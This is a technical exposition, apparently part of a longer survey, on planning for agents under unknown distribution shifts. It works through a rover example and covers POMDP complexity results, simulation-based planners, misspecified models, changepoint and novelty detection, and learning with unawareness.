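A test can be useless even if it takes no resources, because the remaining possible shifts may all call for the same action. The rover should take the steep route whether there is no shift or a sensor shift, so once it has ruled out a wheel shift, it can choose its route without knowing which of the two is true. Knowing would matter if the rover could also spend resources on an inspection after the trip.

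The value of finding out also depends on how long the agent can use the answer. Suppose a wheel shift and no shift are equally likely, and the rover gets a slip reading only when it takes the steep route. The steep route is worth 5.5 on average and the flat one 6, so trying the steep route means giving up 0.5. A negative reading has probability 0.54 and lowers the probability of a wheel shift to 0.31, which makes the steep route worth 6.43 on the next trip. With only one more trip after the first, the expected gain is 0.54 × 0.43 ≈ 0.23, which is less than 0.5, so the rover should take the flat route both times. The expected gain rises to about 0.60 if two more trips remain, and the rover should then try the steep route first.

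A rover that keeps to the flat route may therefore never discover that its wheels are fine. If the operators need a diagnosis, for example to order the right spare part, they can add a final action in which the rover names the shift and earns a reward if it is right. The size of the reward determines how many deliveries the rover will give up for a more reliable diagnosis.

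## How hard is this planning to compute, and how well do practical versions work?

The rover's repair problem is small enough to solve by hand, because it has two possible shifts and few plans worth comparing. Larger problems quickly become impractical to solve. The PWLC form guarantees that a finite list of α-functions gives the exact value, and Ceriscioli and Mohan argue that this form keeps planning tractable because standard α-vector methods still apply. However, the list can be extremely long and each function very large.

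### How the number of plans grows

There is one α-function for every combination of a first action and an assignment of later plans to observations. With N later plans, that makes |A| · N^|O| α-functions, where |A| is the number of actions and |O| the number of observations. For three actions and two observations, the numbers are:

| Actions left | α-functions before pruning |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3 |
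| 2 | 3 × 3² = 27 |
| 3 | 3 × 27² = 2,187 |
| 4 | 3 × 2,187² = 14,348,907 |
| 5 | about 6 × 10¹⁴ |

Solvers shorten the list by pruning, which discards every α-function that is not the highest at any belief. In the repair problem, a rover that may test at most once has six plans. Two make a repair immediately, and the other four test first and assign a repair to each possible reading. Three of the six remain after pruning. With up to three tests there are 1,446 plans, but a solver that prunes at every stage compares only 18 candidates at the last stage, and five remain. Allowing the third test raises the value by at most about 0.01, so an approximate solver could leave it out.

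The number of shifts does not appear in the formula, because adding a shift creates no new plans. But adding a shift makes every α-function longer and means more plans can be the best at some belief, so pruning removes fewer of them. If the rover knew which shift had occurred, a single repair would be best and the list would have one entry.

Chadès, Carwardine and colleagues (2012), in *MOMDPs*, planned the protection of the Gouldian finch, a threatened Australian bird, without knowing which model of its population was correct. Four experts each supplied a model of how the population would respond to four management actions, and the manager could observe which of two states the population was in. With five decisions to make, there are 4³¹ possible plans, or about 4.6 × 10¹⁸. A standard exact solver pruned almost all the candidates, but it still kept 3,753 α-vectors for a problem with only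 eight combinations of state and model. It took 349 seconds.

### How many shifts are on the list?

The length of each α-function depends on how many mechanisms the designer allows to change. The earlier example has ten mechanisms with three alternative versions each, and we assume here that all ten variables are binary. If exactly two mechanisms change, there are 45 ways to choose them and nine combinations of new versions, which makes 405 shifts. The table gives the totals, including "no shift", and its last column shows each total multiplied by the 1,024 states.

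| Mechanisms that may change | Shifts | Pairs of state and shift |
|---|---|---|
| At most one | 31 | 31,744 |
| At most two | 436 | 446,464 |
| At most three | 3,676 | 3,764,224 |
| Any number | 1,048,576 | 1,073,741,824 |

Storing the models is easy. With two parents per variable, 160 numbers per action describe all the shifts in the last row. But an exact joint belief and each α-function need an entry for every pair of state and shift. With at most two changes, a list of α-functions as long as the one for the finches would contain about 1.7 billion numbers.

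Planning can take much less computation if the agent sees most of the variables. If it sees eight of the ten, only four combinations of the hidden variables are possible at any time, so with at most two changes its belief has at most 1,744 nonzero entries. Chadès and colleagues used this idea in a second version of the finch problem, with 81 visible states and two models. An exact solver that treated the visible states like hidden ones took 704 seconds to plan four decisions, while one that handled visible and hidden states separately took 0.59 seconds.

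### What does a continuous shift set require?

Some shifts, such as an unknown false-alarm rate, can take any value in a range. A computer then can't store each α-function as a list of values and needs another finite description.

Polynomials like the one for the rover's two-test plan are exact, but they grow with the number of observations because each observation multiplies the formula by an unknown rate or by one minus that rate. After 20 observations, the polynomial has up to 21 coefficients if there is one unknown rate, and up to 10,626 if there are four, as in a mechanism with two binary parents.

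A grid is simpler but less precise. With values 0.05 apart, one rate has 21 values and four rates have 194,481 combinations. The true rate is never more than 0.025 from the nearest grid value. In the rover's choice between the steep and the flat route, an error of that size in the slip probability loses at most 0.25 per trip on average.

The agent can also draw a few thousand combinations of rates at random from its prior. The number of samples then doesn't have to grow with the number of unknown rates, but if there are many rates, the samples might all be far from the true ones.

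### Complexity results

Computer scientists classify problems by how quickly the time or memory needed to solve them grows with the size of the problem. The class P contains problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time. PSPACE contains those that it can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. A PSPACE-complete problem is at least as hard as every other problem in PSPACE, which includes the better-known class NP. Researchers generally expect PSPACE-complete problems to take exponential time in the worst case.

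Planning for a fixed number of steps can be solved in polynomial time if the agent sees the state and knows the model. The planner finds the best action for each state at the last step, then works backwards one step at a time. With 1,024 states, three actions and ten steps, this takes about 31 million multiplications.

If the agent still sees every state but knows only that the true model is one of several, finding the policy with the best worst-case result across those models becomes PSPACE-complete. Chadès and colleagues proved that maximizing the average reward under a known prior over the models is also PSPACE-complete. An unknown shift is therefore enough to make planning hard, even without hidden state variables.

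*Horizon-Free and Variance-Dependent Reinforcement Learning for Latent Markov Decision Processes* (2022) notes that the best policy for such a problem may depend on the whole history. An agent that knows the model needs only the current state, but otherwise earlier transitions are evidence about the model. The number of possible histories grows exponentially with the number of steps.

The proof by Chadès and colleagues starts from a diagnosis problem. An agent has a list of equally likely conditions and can ask a limited number of questions to narrow them down. It earns a reward for identifying the true condition. The rover's choice of tests before a repair is a small example. Deciding whether some strategy reaches a given average reward was already known to be PSPACE-hard. Chadès and colleagues turn each condition into a model and each question into an action, so a fast planner for unknown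 models would also solve every diagnosis problem of this kind quickly.

Planning in an ordinary POMDP is already PSPACE-complete, and an unknown shift doesn't move it into a harder class. With a prior over shifts, this follows from adding the shift to the state. Brice and colleagues proved it in 2026 for planning against the worst-case shift. Writing down a whole policy can take exponential space, so their method guesses the policy one action at a time. After finishing a branch, it erases the actions and keeps only the expected reward in each environment.

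*On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) examines which restrictions make the worst-case problem easier. The table combines its results with earlier ones.

| What the agent can observe | One known model | Worst of several models |
|---|---|---|
| The full state | P | PSPACE-complete |
| Nothing | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Part of the state, with no randomness in transitions or observations | NP-complete | NP-complete |
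| Part of the state, in general | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

The first row remains PSPACE-complete even if the models differ only in how they label the states, so changing only a sensor can make planning hard. Suppose the rover can read the name of every street, but someone has rearranged the signs in one of several known ways. The streets and the effects of driving are unchanged, but the rover can no longer tell from a sign where it is, so it faces the same difficulty as an agent with a partial view.

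Planning is easier for some sensor faults. Bovy and colleagues consider a sensor that reveals the full state with the same probability everywhere and otherwise reveals nothing. If this probability is the only unknown, raising it can never lower the reward an agent can achieve, so the worst environment is the one with the lowest probability. The agent can plan for that environment alone, and this planning problem is in NP. This doesn't work for the rover's sensor shift, because its false alarms change what a positive reading means.

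Planning is also hard when the agent's memory is limited. Finding the best policy with a given amount of memory is NP-complete for one POMDP. Bovy and colleagues prove that finding the limited-memory policy with the best worst-case performance across several POMDPs is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem lies between NP and PSPACE.

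These results are about the hardest cases, and a particular problem can be much easier. In the repair task, the rover's belief depends only on how many of its parked readings were positive and how many were negative, not on their order. With up to 20 tests, there are about 2.1 million possible sequences of readings but only 231 different beliefs, so a planner can find the exact solution quickly.

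The results measure a problem's size by its full transition tables. Ten binary variables have 1,024 states, and 30 have more than a billion, so a method that takes polynomial time in the number of states can still take exponential time in the number of variables.

### How far ahead can exact solvers plan?

Brice and colleagues tested their exact algorithm, which prunes as it goes, with a limit of one hour per problem. On a navigation problem with 48 reachable states and two environments, the algorithm took 0.02 seconds to plan two steps, while the earlier tool from Bovy and colleagues, set to allow no approximation error, took 304 seconds. But planning six steps took the new algorithm 914 seconds, about 41,000 times as long as planning two.

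The number of environments affected computing time less than the number of steps did. A RockSample problem with 35 environments and 574 states took 784 seconds for five steps, while one with seven environments and 192 states took 3,477 seconds for six. The longest plan in the tests had seven steps.

Many tasks need longer plans. With a discount factor of 0.95 and rewards of up to 10 per step, everything after the first seven steps can still be worth almost 140. A planner has to look 104 steps ahead to guarantee that the rest is worth less than 1. No algorithm can compute the exact value for an unlimited number of steps in every POMDP, so planners for such tasks have to approximate.

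One common approach computes α-vectors only for selected beliefs, which the solver finds by simulating the agent's possible actions and observations. Chadès and colleagues tested SARSOP, a solver of this type, on the finch problems with no limit on the number of steps. After half an hour on the problem with four models, SARSOP's value function was still changing by 0.066 between successive rounds, compared with 1.28 for a traditional method that spread its beliefs over a regular grid. On the problem with 81 visible states, SARSOP brought the change below 0.001 in 423 seconds, and a version that separated visible from hidden variables took 19 seconds.

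### Planning by simulation

Ceriscioli and Mohan report no experiments, so the evidence about practical performance comes from planners for related models. Several of these planners are based on POMCP, a 2010 method that plans while the agent acts instead of solving the problem for every belief.

POMCP represents the belief by a collection of sampled states, or particles. To choose an action, it draws a particle, simulates a possible future from there, records the reward, and repeats this many times. The results form a tree of actions and observations. Within the tree, each simulation picks the action with the highest value of

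Q(h, a) + c · √(log(N(h) + 1) / N(h, a))

Here Q(h, a) is the average reward so far from taking action a after history h, N(h) is the number of visits to that history, and N(h, a) is the number of times the planner has tried a there in simulation. The second term favours actions that the planner has rarely tried, and the constant c sets the strength of that preference. After the simulations, the agent takes the action with the highest average reward, observes the result and starts again.

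In *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search*, Katt, Oliehoek and Amato (2018) extended this to Bayes-adaptive POMDPs, where each particle contains a state and a full set of transition counts. Copying those counts for every simulation is slow, because a problem with 1,024 states needs more than a million counts per action for the transitions alone. One of their improvements is to draw a complete model from the counts at the start of each simulation and use it throughout, so the planner doesn't have to copy or update counts. They prove that this converges to the same solution as the slower method.

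The same idea suits a shift set, although these planners were not designed for one. Each particle would pair a state with a shift, and the shift would stay fixed during each simulation. A simulated step would need one random draw per variable, so it would take the same amount of work with 31 shifts as with a million.

This approach can miss rare shifts. If a shift has a prior probability of 0.001 and the agent draws 1,000 particles, there is a 37% chance that none of them contains it, and ordinary updates could then never add it.

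Katt and colleagues' factored agent addresses a similar problem, in which all the particles end up with the same graph. When its recent observations become too improbable under its current belief, the agent creates new particles from the full history. It samples a sequence of hidden states that could explain the observations, samples a graph that fits this sequence, and then recounts the transitions.

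Besides the tiger and navigation tasks, this agent was tested on a plane that has to avoid a moving obstacle. A collision gives a reward of −1,000, and each move up or down gives −1. The agent initially believed that the obstacle would stay where it was 90% of the time, when the true figure was 50%. Over 500 episodes, it did better than both the agent without a factored model and an agent that knew the correct graph from the start but never renewed its particles. None of the agents had finished learning by then. The prior favored the wrong probabilities for the obstacle's movement but allowed for the true ones, so this was a test of learning within the model.

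### A robot with six hypotheses

*On-Robot Bayesian Reinforcement Learning for POMDPs* (Nguyen, Katt and colleagues, 2023) tested a similar planner on a real robot. The robot had a reliable simulator of its own movements, so it only had to learn how the people it worked with would behave. A causal agent with a sparse shift set likewise keeps the reliable parts of its model and learns only the rest.

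In the first task, the robot brought three tools to a worker who needed them in an unknown order. It started by treating all six orders as equally likely. In its first episode, it collected all three tools before delivering any, which works for every order but keeps the worker waiting. By the third episode, it fetched each tool as the worker needed it, and it earned nearly as much as a planner that knew the order. In the second task, it had to find out how fast two workers were, from six possibilities, and within ten episodes it matched a planner that knew their speeds. Both results are averages over five runs. Each decision used 1,024 simulations and took about 2.5 seconds.

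Nguyen and colleagues compared the method in simulation with four learning agents that had no such prior. DreamerV2, which learns its own model of the environment, needed about 1,000 episodes of the first task to reach the level that the Bayesian planner reached in five. In the second task, DreamerV2 needed about 2,500 episodes and the planner needed ten. Much of this gap comes from the prior. The planner started with neural networks already trained on simulated data for each of its six hypotheses, which always included the true one.

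A fairer comparison is with BADDr, an earlier Bayesian method that learns all parts of the model together. The new planner did better than BADDr when both had the same initial training. A version of the new planner that separated known from unknown parts only in the observation model did about as well as the new planner, so the benefit in this task did not depend on separating them in the transition model.

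In another test, the planner had a wrong sensor model. The robot's reading of which tools it carried was correct 85% of the time, but the prior came from simulations in which it was correct only 50% of the time. The planner still learned faster than the two strongest other agents. This is encouraging for designers who know which mechanism is uncertain but have poor estimates of its parameters.

### A causal planner for confounding

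Cannizzaro and Kunze (2023), in *CAR-DESPOT*, combined a causal model with a POMDP planner to handle confounding, where a hidden cause affects both the agent's recorded actions and their results. The environment follows the same rules throughout, so the tests involve no distribution shift.

The test environment is a small grid where a robot has to reach a goal without hitting an obstacle. In one square, a magnet sometimes turns the robot's sense of direction by 90 degrees. In the recorded data, the robot mostly chose "up" there when the magnet had disturbed it, so "up" seldom moved it up. Conditioning on the recorded action gives a probability of about 0.19 that "up" moves the robot up, but the probability is about 0.72 when the planner itself chooses "up". A planner that uses 0.19 avoids the square and takes a longer route, while CAR-DESPOT uses 0.72.

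Cannizzaro and Kunze ran each planner 100 times with a model learned from data and 100 times with the true model. The table gives average discounted rewards with standard errors.

| Planner | Learned model | True model |
|---|---|---|
| Conditions on the action | 0.74 ± 7.73 | 10.81 ± 8.53 |
| CAR-DESPOT | 21.93 ± 9.21 | 15.54 ± 9.34 |

The differences are in the expected direction but small relative to the errors, at less than half a standard error with the true model and about 1.8 standard errors with the learned model. The choice of route is clearer evidence. With the learned model, CAR-DESPOT took the short route in all 100 runs, while the other planner took it in only four. The method is also slow, with a search budget of 150 seconds per step on a grid of just 12 states.

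### Agents that learn what can change

Some agents don't need a list of shifts because they learn what varies between environments. AdaRL, from 2021, trains in several environments and describes each one with a few numbers called change factors. It also learns a graph of which parts of the environment these factors affect. In a new environment, it estimates the factors from a small sample and feeds them to a policy that needs no further training. In a pole-balancing task, some of the gravity values tested were outside the training range, but gravity had also varied during training.

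FANS-RL, from 2022, represents changes in the environment with separate factors that can vary both between and within episodes. It earned more reward than earlier methods that put all changes into one shared vector. COREP, from 2023, learns a graph-based description of the state that is meant to stay stable while the environment changes, without explicitly estimating those changes.

Like hidden-parameter models, agents of this kind can learn a change factor only if it varies in their training data.

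## What happens when the change lies outside the agent's model?

Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses an agent already has. If all of them are wrong, their probabilities still add up to 1, and the agent can become almost certain of a false hypothesis.

### The true shift is missing

Suppose the rover considers only "no shift" and "wheel shift", with prior odds of 8 to 1, but in fact the sensor has shifted. While the rover drives, 66% of its readings are positive. The logarithm of the odds in favour of a wheel shift therefore rises on average by

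0.66 · ln(0.66/0.26) + 0.34 · ln(0.34/0.74) ≈ 0.35

per reading. After 20 readings, the odds are typically about 140 to 1 in favour of a wheel shift, which has not happened. The rover keeps to the flat route and loses 2 per trip, and further driving readings only make it more certain.

The general result uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how badly a distribution q predicts observations that come from p:

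D(p‖q) = Σ_o p(o) · ln(p(o) / q(o))

If the observations come from p*, each one changes the log odds of shift σ against shift τ by D(p*‖p_τ) − D(p*‖p_σ) on average, so the evidence favours the shift with the smaller divergence from p*. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, proved that under certain conditions the posterior becomes confined to a particular set of hypotheses even when the model is wrong. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, showed that for a very broad class of models the posterior concentrates near the hypotheses with the smallest divergence from p*.

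The closest hypothesis can be good enough. Suppose the wheels have changed, but to a slip probability that is not on the list. If the list contains only 0.2 and 0.7, the rover settles on 0.7 when the true value is above about 0.44 and on 0.2 when it is below. It then picks the wrong route only when the true value is between 0.40 and 0.44, and loses less than 0.5 per trip. A coarse list of values for the mechanism that changed therefore does little harm here, but leaving out that mechanism does more, because the divergence measures errors in predicting readings, not rewards.

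Berk also shows that the posterior need not converge. At a slip probability of about 0.444, the rover's two hypotheses are equally close to the truth, and the log odds move up and down with no average drift. Given enough readings, the rover will repeatedly go from being nearly certain of one hypothesis to being nearly certain of the other.

An agent's own choices can produce a similar cycle, because they determine which observations it gets. Suppose the rover's hypotheses are "no shift" and "worn tyres", and worn tyres would slip with probability 0.7 on the slope and 0.3 on the flat, where slips do no harm. In fact the tyres are fine, but a leak has made the slope wet, so the wheels slip with probability 0.7 on the slope and never on the flat. The log odds of worn tyres against no shift then rise by 0.35 per trip on the slope and fall by 0.16 per trip on the flat. A rover that always picks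 the route that looks better for the next trip therefore keeps switching between the two. In the long run it takes the slope on about 31% of its trips and loses 3 each time. Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto (2019) study this kind of agent in *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* and note that its actions sometimes do not converge.

### A missing variable

Suppose the slip sensor is optical, and rain both wets the slope and blurs the lens. The rover's model leaves out rain, so wetter weather changes two of its mechanisms, raising the slip probability to 0.7 and the false-alarm rate to 0.6. In a model that included rain, the same weather would change only one mechanism, the distribution of rain.

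A prior that favours few changes then misleads the rover. If each shift has an independent probability of 0.1, a sensor shift alone is nine times as probable as both shifts. Readings taken while parked soon show that the sensor has changed, but they contain no information about the wheels. The rate of positive readings while driving is 0.81 if both have changed and 0.66 if only the sensor has, so each reading taken while driving adds about 0.055 to the log odds in favour of both. The rover needs about 32 such readings before it prefers the flat route, and it loses 3 on each of those trips. If its model had included rain with a probability of 0.1, it would have switched to the flat route as soon as it knew that the sensor had changed.

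Rain can also continue from one step to the next. When it does, earlier readings contain information about the next step that the rover's current state does not, so the Markov property fails for the remaining variables.

Mameche, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth (2024), in *Identifying Confounding from Causal Mechanism Shifts*, illustrate the problem with a linear model. A hidden Z affects both X and Y, and X also affects Y:

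X = αZ + noise, Y = βX + γZ + noise

If only the variance of Z changes, the distribution of X changes, and so does the slope of Y on X. With v for the variance of Z and w for that of the noise in X, the slope is

β + αγv / (w + α²v)

With all the other constants equal to 1, raising v from 1 to 4 raises the slope from 1.5 to 1.8. Mameche and colleagues describe a special case where the slope stays the same, because the formula printed in their paper omits a term. The corrected slope always changes with v if Z affects both variables and X has some noise of its own.

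Reddy and Balasubramanian (2024), in *Detecting and Measuring Confounding Using Causal Mechanism Shifts*, call the assumption that no common cause is missing "unrealistic and empirically untestable". One of their measures compares conditioning on a variable with intervening on it, for each variable in a pair. For the rover without rain, learning of a slip changes the probability of a positive reading by as much as forcing a slip does. Learning of a positive reading also changes the probability of a slip, but forcing a positive reading does not. If rain affects both variables, conditioning and intervening give different results in both directions. The measure is therefore zero unless both differences are above zero.

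Mameche and colleagues prove guarantees that hold as the number of domains grows, so these methods are mainly useful to designers who have records from many domains.

### A new causal link

A shift can also add a causal link. For example, freezing weather might make the sensor's accuracy depend on the battery level. Suppose the false-alarm rate is then 0.2 when the battery is full and 1 when it is low, and the battery is in each state half the time. The average rate is 0.6, the same as in the sensor shift on the rover's list, but 0.6 is wrong at both battery levels.

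| Battery | False-alarm rate | Slip probability after a positive reading |
|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.2 | 0.53 |
| Low | 1 | 0.18 |
| Rover's model | 0.6 | 0.27 |

Inspecting after the steep route is worthwhile if the probability of a slip is above 0.4. The rover should therefore inspect after a positive reading when its battery is full, which would gain it 0.22 per trip on average, but it never does so when it uses its own model. Its diagnosis also depends on when it last charged, because readings taken while parked with a full battery favour "no shift" and those taken while parked with a low battery favour a sensor shift.

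A designer can expand the shift set to include a version of the model with the new arrow, but it is hard to know which arrow to add. In a model with ten binary variables, a variable's parents can be any of the ten variables from the previous step or any that come before it in the current step's ordering, giving 145 possible arrows. If each variable has two parents, the model uses 20 of these arrows, and any of the other 125 could appear.

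A new link between known variables is still a soft intervention. However, Richens and Everitt note that interventions do not naturally represent some shifts, including selection bias and changes in the set of variables.

### The shift changes again

The joint belief update assumes that the shift stays the same throughout the task. If the shift changes partway through, earlier evidence makes the agent slower to detect the change. Suppose the rover takes 50 parked readings with a working sensor, and then the mounting comes loose. Each reading from the working sensor lowers the log odds of a sensor shift by 0.55 on average, and each reading from the loose sensor raises them by 0.75. Starting from prior odds of 8 to 1 against, the rover needs about 40 readings from the loose sensor before it considers a sensor shift as probable as no shift. After 500 good readings, it would need about 370.

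The remedy is to give the shift its own transition probabilities. If q(σ′ | σ) is the probability that σ gives way to σ′ before the next step, the update becomes

b′(s′, σ′) = O(s′, o′) / P(o′ | a, b) · Σ_σ q(σ′ | σ) Σ_s P(s′ | s, a, σ′) b(s, σ)

The old rule is the special case where one shift never changes to another. With a 1% chance per step that the mounting comes loose, the probability of a sensor shift never falls far below 1%, however many good readings came before. The rover then needs only five or six readings from the loose sensor to raise that probability to 50%. But false alarms also mislead it more easily, and two in a row from a working sensor can raise the probability of a sensor shift from about 2% to 42%.

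*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) traces this idea to hidden-mode Markov decision processes, from 1999. In these, the environment switches at random between a few hidden modes, each with its own dynamics. A later version draws a duration for each mode, which models something like a rain shower better than a constant chance of ending at each step. The formalism is still used, for example in *Reinforcement Learning in Switching Non-Stationary Markov Decision Processes* (2025), where the rewards can change along with the dynamics.

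*Multi-Agent Informational Learning Processes* (2020) notes that every hidden-mode model has an equivalent POMDP. The value function for a fixed number of steps therefore remains piecewise linear and convex. The same paper points out that these models assume few modes and infrequent changes. For the 31 shifts that change at most one of ten mechanisms, q has 930 free parameters. Letting each mechanism switch independently between its four versions requires only 120, but it also allows several mechanisms to change at once, which expands the shift set to more than a million combinations.

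Some models only limit how fast the environment can change, without listing modes. *Decision Making in Non-Stationary Environments with Policy-Augmented Search* (2024) contrasts this approach with hidden modes. If tyre wear raises the slip probability by at most 0.01 per trip, a rover that starts at 0.2 can take the steep route 20 times before the flat one could become better. This approach suits gradual wear but not a sudden fault.

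The agent may also cause the shift. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) criticizes methods based on hidden modes and hidden parameters for assuming that past actions do not influence change. Driving on slopes wears down tyres, so the rover's q should depend on the action. The enlarged POMDP allows this, but the designer has to specify how much wear each action causes.

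### When the prior rules out "no shift"

Another problem with the uniform prior that Ceriscioli and Mohan suggest is that, when the shift set is continuous, it gives every point, including "no shift", a probability of zero, which no observation can raise.

If the false-alarm rate is the only unknown, this does limited harm. With a uniform prior over rates from 0 to 1, the rover initially expects a rate of 0.5. A positive reading on the slope then raises the probability of a slip to only 0.31, so the rover skips an inspection that would be worthwhile with a working sensor. A few readings taken while parked correct this, because they move the expected rate towards 0.1, even though the probability of exactly 0.1 stays at zero.

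The problem is worse with ten mechanisms, because a uniform density over all their possible versions implies, with probability 1, that all ten have changed. This contradicts the assumption that shifts are sparse and makes the agent relearn numbers it already had.

The designer can avoid this by giving "no shift" its own probability, say 0.8, and spreading the other 0.2 evenly over all false-alarm rates. If six of ten parked readings are positive, the probability of a change rises from 0.2 to about 0.994, and the estimated new rate is 0.58. If only one is positive, the probability of "no shift" rises from 0.8 to about 0.94. The same approach works for several mechanisms if each has its own probability of being unchanged. The planning theorem still holds because a plan's expected value is linear in this kind of belief too.

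### Checking whether any hypothesis fits

A predictive check computes how probable the observations are under each hypothesis, instead of finding which hypothesis explains them best. For example, the rover might consider only "no shift" and "wheel shift" when its sensor is faulty. If it parks for ten readings, both hypotheses predict about one false alarm, and both give six or more a probability of about 0.00015. Six or more alarms would leave the odds between the hypotheses unchanged under Bayes' rule, because both predict the readings equally badly, but the check would show that something is wrong with both.

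The designer has to choose a threshold for the check:

| Raise an alert at | Chance of an alert with a working sensor | Chance of an alert after a sensor shift |
|---|---|---|
| 4 or more of 10 | 0.013 | 0.95 |
| 6 or more of 10 | 0.00015 | 0.63 |

A check can expose a false hypothesis only through observations that the hypothesis predicts badly. Once the rover believes in a wheel shift, driving readings would never raise an alert, because that hypothesis predicts 66% positive readings. The rover's two hypotheses make the same prediction for parked readings, so parking to run the test has no value in its plan. The designer has to schedule such tests from outside the plan.

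### Detecting novelty with learned models

Recent work applies similar checks to world models that agents learn from data. *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) proposes that a trained robot keep predicting its next few states while it works, so that it can detect a slippery surface or a defective actuator. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) uses errors in predicted observations and rewards to trigger new learning, flagging a change when either error is more than three standard deviations from its recent average. It tracks both because rewards alone can give a late signal, and observations alone do not show whether the change affects the task.

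Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2023), in *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, argue that a hand-set threshold requires some knowledge of the changes to come. Their method takes its threshold from the model. It compares four versions of the model's belief about the current state, based on the history and the current image, on the history alone, on the image alone, or on neither. It flags a novelty when

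D(both‖history) > D(both‖neither) − D(both‖image)

The left side measures how unexpected the image is under the model, given the history. The right side measures how much closer the model gets to the full belief from the image alone than from no information. In a familiar environment, a well-trained model predicts the image from the history, so the left side is small. Zollicoffer and colleagues tested the method on changes such as added lava in a grid world and invisible cars in a video game, and it had an advantage over earlier detectors. They think it is generally impossible to model every novelty in advance, which is also the basic objection to relying on a shift set alone.

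Once an agent has detected a change, it can stop and wait for an operator or try to adapt. Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, compares ways of adapting for a simulated walking robot. The detector standardizes the model's current prediction error against its recent values, which gives z_t, and accumulates the excess:

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

The detector reports a change when S_t exceeds 8. Because the sum can't fall below zero, a long normal period doesn't delay detection the way it did for the rover with the loose mounting. When gravity doubled, the detector reacted within 200 to 1,000 frames in all three runs, with no false alarm beforehand. But it is designed to adapt to slow drift, so it could miss gradual tyre wear.

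Yang then compared three responses, all starting at the known moment of the change: keeping all the old data, restarting the part of the model that predicts the dynamics, and deleting all but the latest 10,000 of about 150,000 stored transitions. The table shows the average reward per episode over three runs.

| Change | Frames after the change | Keep all data | Restart the dynamics model | Delete old data |
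|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gravity doubled | First 30,000 | 268 | 171 | 323 |
| Gravity doubled | Next 60,000 | 256 | 441 | 459 |
| Motor strength halved | First 30,000 | 172 | 183 | 278 |
| Motor strength halved | Next 60,000 | 173 | 440 | 467 |

Deleting old data gave the fastest recovery, although the last two methods ended up about equal. When gravity rose by only 50%, keeping the data was better, with a reward of about 900 against 716 for deleting it, because much of the old experience was still valid. Yang's explanation for the main result is that these shifts change how states evolve but not how observations relate to states, so the robot can keep the part of its model that interprets observations. That is a sparse-shift assumption, and a sensor fault would violate it. If the agent could tell which mechanism had changed, a causal model would let it delete only the data about that mechanism.

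*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) describes an agent that comes closer to locating the change. The agent has explicit rules about what each action does, and it resumes learning when its observations repeatedly contradict them. A contradicted rule indicates where the model is wrong, although it may not correspond to a single causal mechanism.

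A planner can also try to avoid unfamiliar situations. *Bounding Distributional Shifts in World Modeling through Novelty Detection* (2025) penalizes actions whose predicted outcomes look unlike the training data. This helps when a plan would lead the agent somewhere new. It would not help the rover after a wheel shift, because the old model still predicts a familiar outcome for the slope.

### A hypothesis for "something else"

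The designer could reserve some probability for "something else", so that the agent can lose confidence in its whole list. But Bayes' rule can't update this hypothesis until it assigns probabilities to observations. Suppose "something else" has a prior probability of 0.01, and the rover's other hypotheses all predict a false-alarm rate of 0.1. Six positives in ten parked readings raise the probability of "something else" to 0.94 if it means that each reading is positive with probability 0.5, but only to 0.45 if it means a probability of 0.9.

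It also needs a value for each action. Suppose the rover can call a technician, which is worth 4, or take the flat route, which is normally worth 6. With a probability of 0.94 for "something else", the rover should call if the designer assumes the flat route is worth 0 in that case, and take the flat route if the designer assumes it is worth 5. The readings do not show which assumption is right.

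A more flexible version would learn the rate of positive readings for each action, as a Bayes-adaptive model does. The rover would then learn to predict its readings, but it still could not work out the value of the steep route, because its rewards depend on slips that it never observes. For the same reason, it can't always tell apart the shifts on its list.

### Learning about what the model lacks

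Another option is to let the model grow. Innes and Lascarides (2019), in *Learning Factored Markov Decision Processes with Unawareness*, study an agent that starts out unaware of some variables and actions and learns about them from an expert. There are three ways this can happen:

- When the agent performs badly enough, the expert names a better action, which may be new to the agent.
- When two pieces of advice conflict for situations that look identical to the agent, it asks which variable differs between them.
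- When no reward function over the known variables fits the rewards received, it asks what else the reward depends on.

For example, an expert might tell the rover that the steep route was better on Monday and the flat one on Tuesday, although both days looked the same to the rover. This conflict shows that the rover's model lacks a relevant variable. The rover could then ask what differed, and the expert might answer that it rained on Tuesday.

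The agent then has to add the new variable Z to its existing beliefs. For each variable, it assigns a probability to every possible set of parents. It multiplies the probability of each old set by 1 − ρ, and gives the same set with Z added ρ times the old probability. With ρ = 0.1, a belief of 0.9 that the reading depends only on slips becomes 0.81 for slips alone and 0.09 for slips and rain. The old hypotheses keep their relative probabilities, and Innes and Lascarides compare this to "reverse Bayesianism", in which the set of hypotheses expands over time. The agent discards its old counts, because they contain no values for Z, but uses the predictions it learned from them as the starting point for new ones.

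Innes and Lascarides prove that if every variable matters to the best policy, the agent's average loss against that policy eventually falls to a level the expert tolerates, whatever the agent was unaware of at the start. They tested the method on a version of the coffee-fetching robot with six variables and four actions. The robot initially knew only one variable (whether the user has coffee) and one action (moving). It learned the best policy faster than an agent that started again after each discovery. The results were similar for a factory task with 774,144 combinations of state and action. With a more tolerant expert, the coffee robot never learned that it could fetch an umbrella, because its policy was already good enough for the expert not to step in.

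Earlier approaches did not use an expert. Innes and Lascarides describe one by Rong, from 2016, in which a special exploring action reveals unknown actions at random, in a problem with about 1,000 states. Another, the infinite POMDP, allows an unlimited number of hidden states. Those states have no agreed meaning, so an agent can't easily ask a person about them or use them to explain its decisions.

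The guarantee depends on an expert who knows the true model and never makes a mistake, and few operators meet that standard after an unexpected change. It also assumes that the agent can observe a variable as soon as it learns that the variable exists. A rover without a rain gauge could add rain to its model only as another hidden variable, and would have to infer the weather from a slip sensor that the rain has made unreliable.
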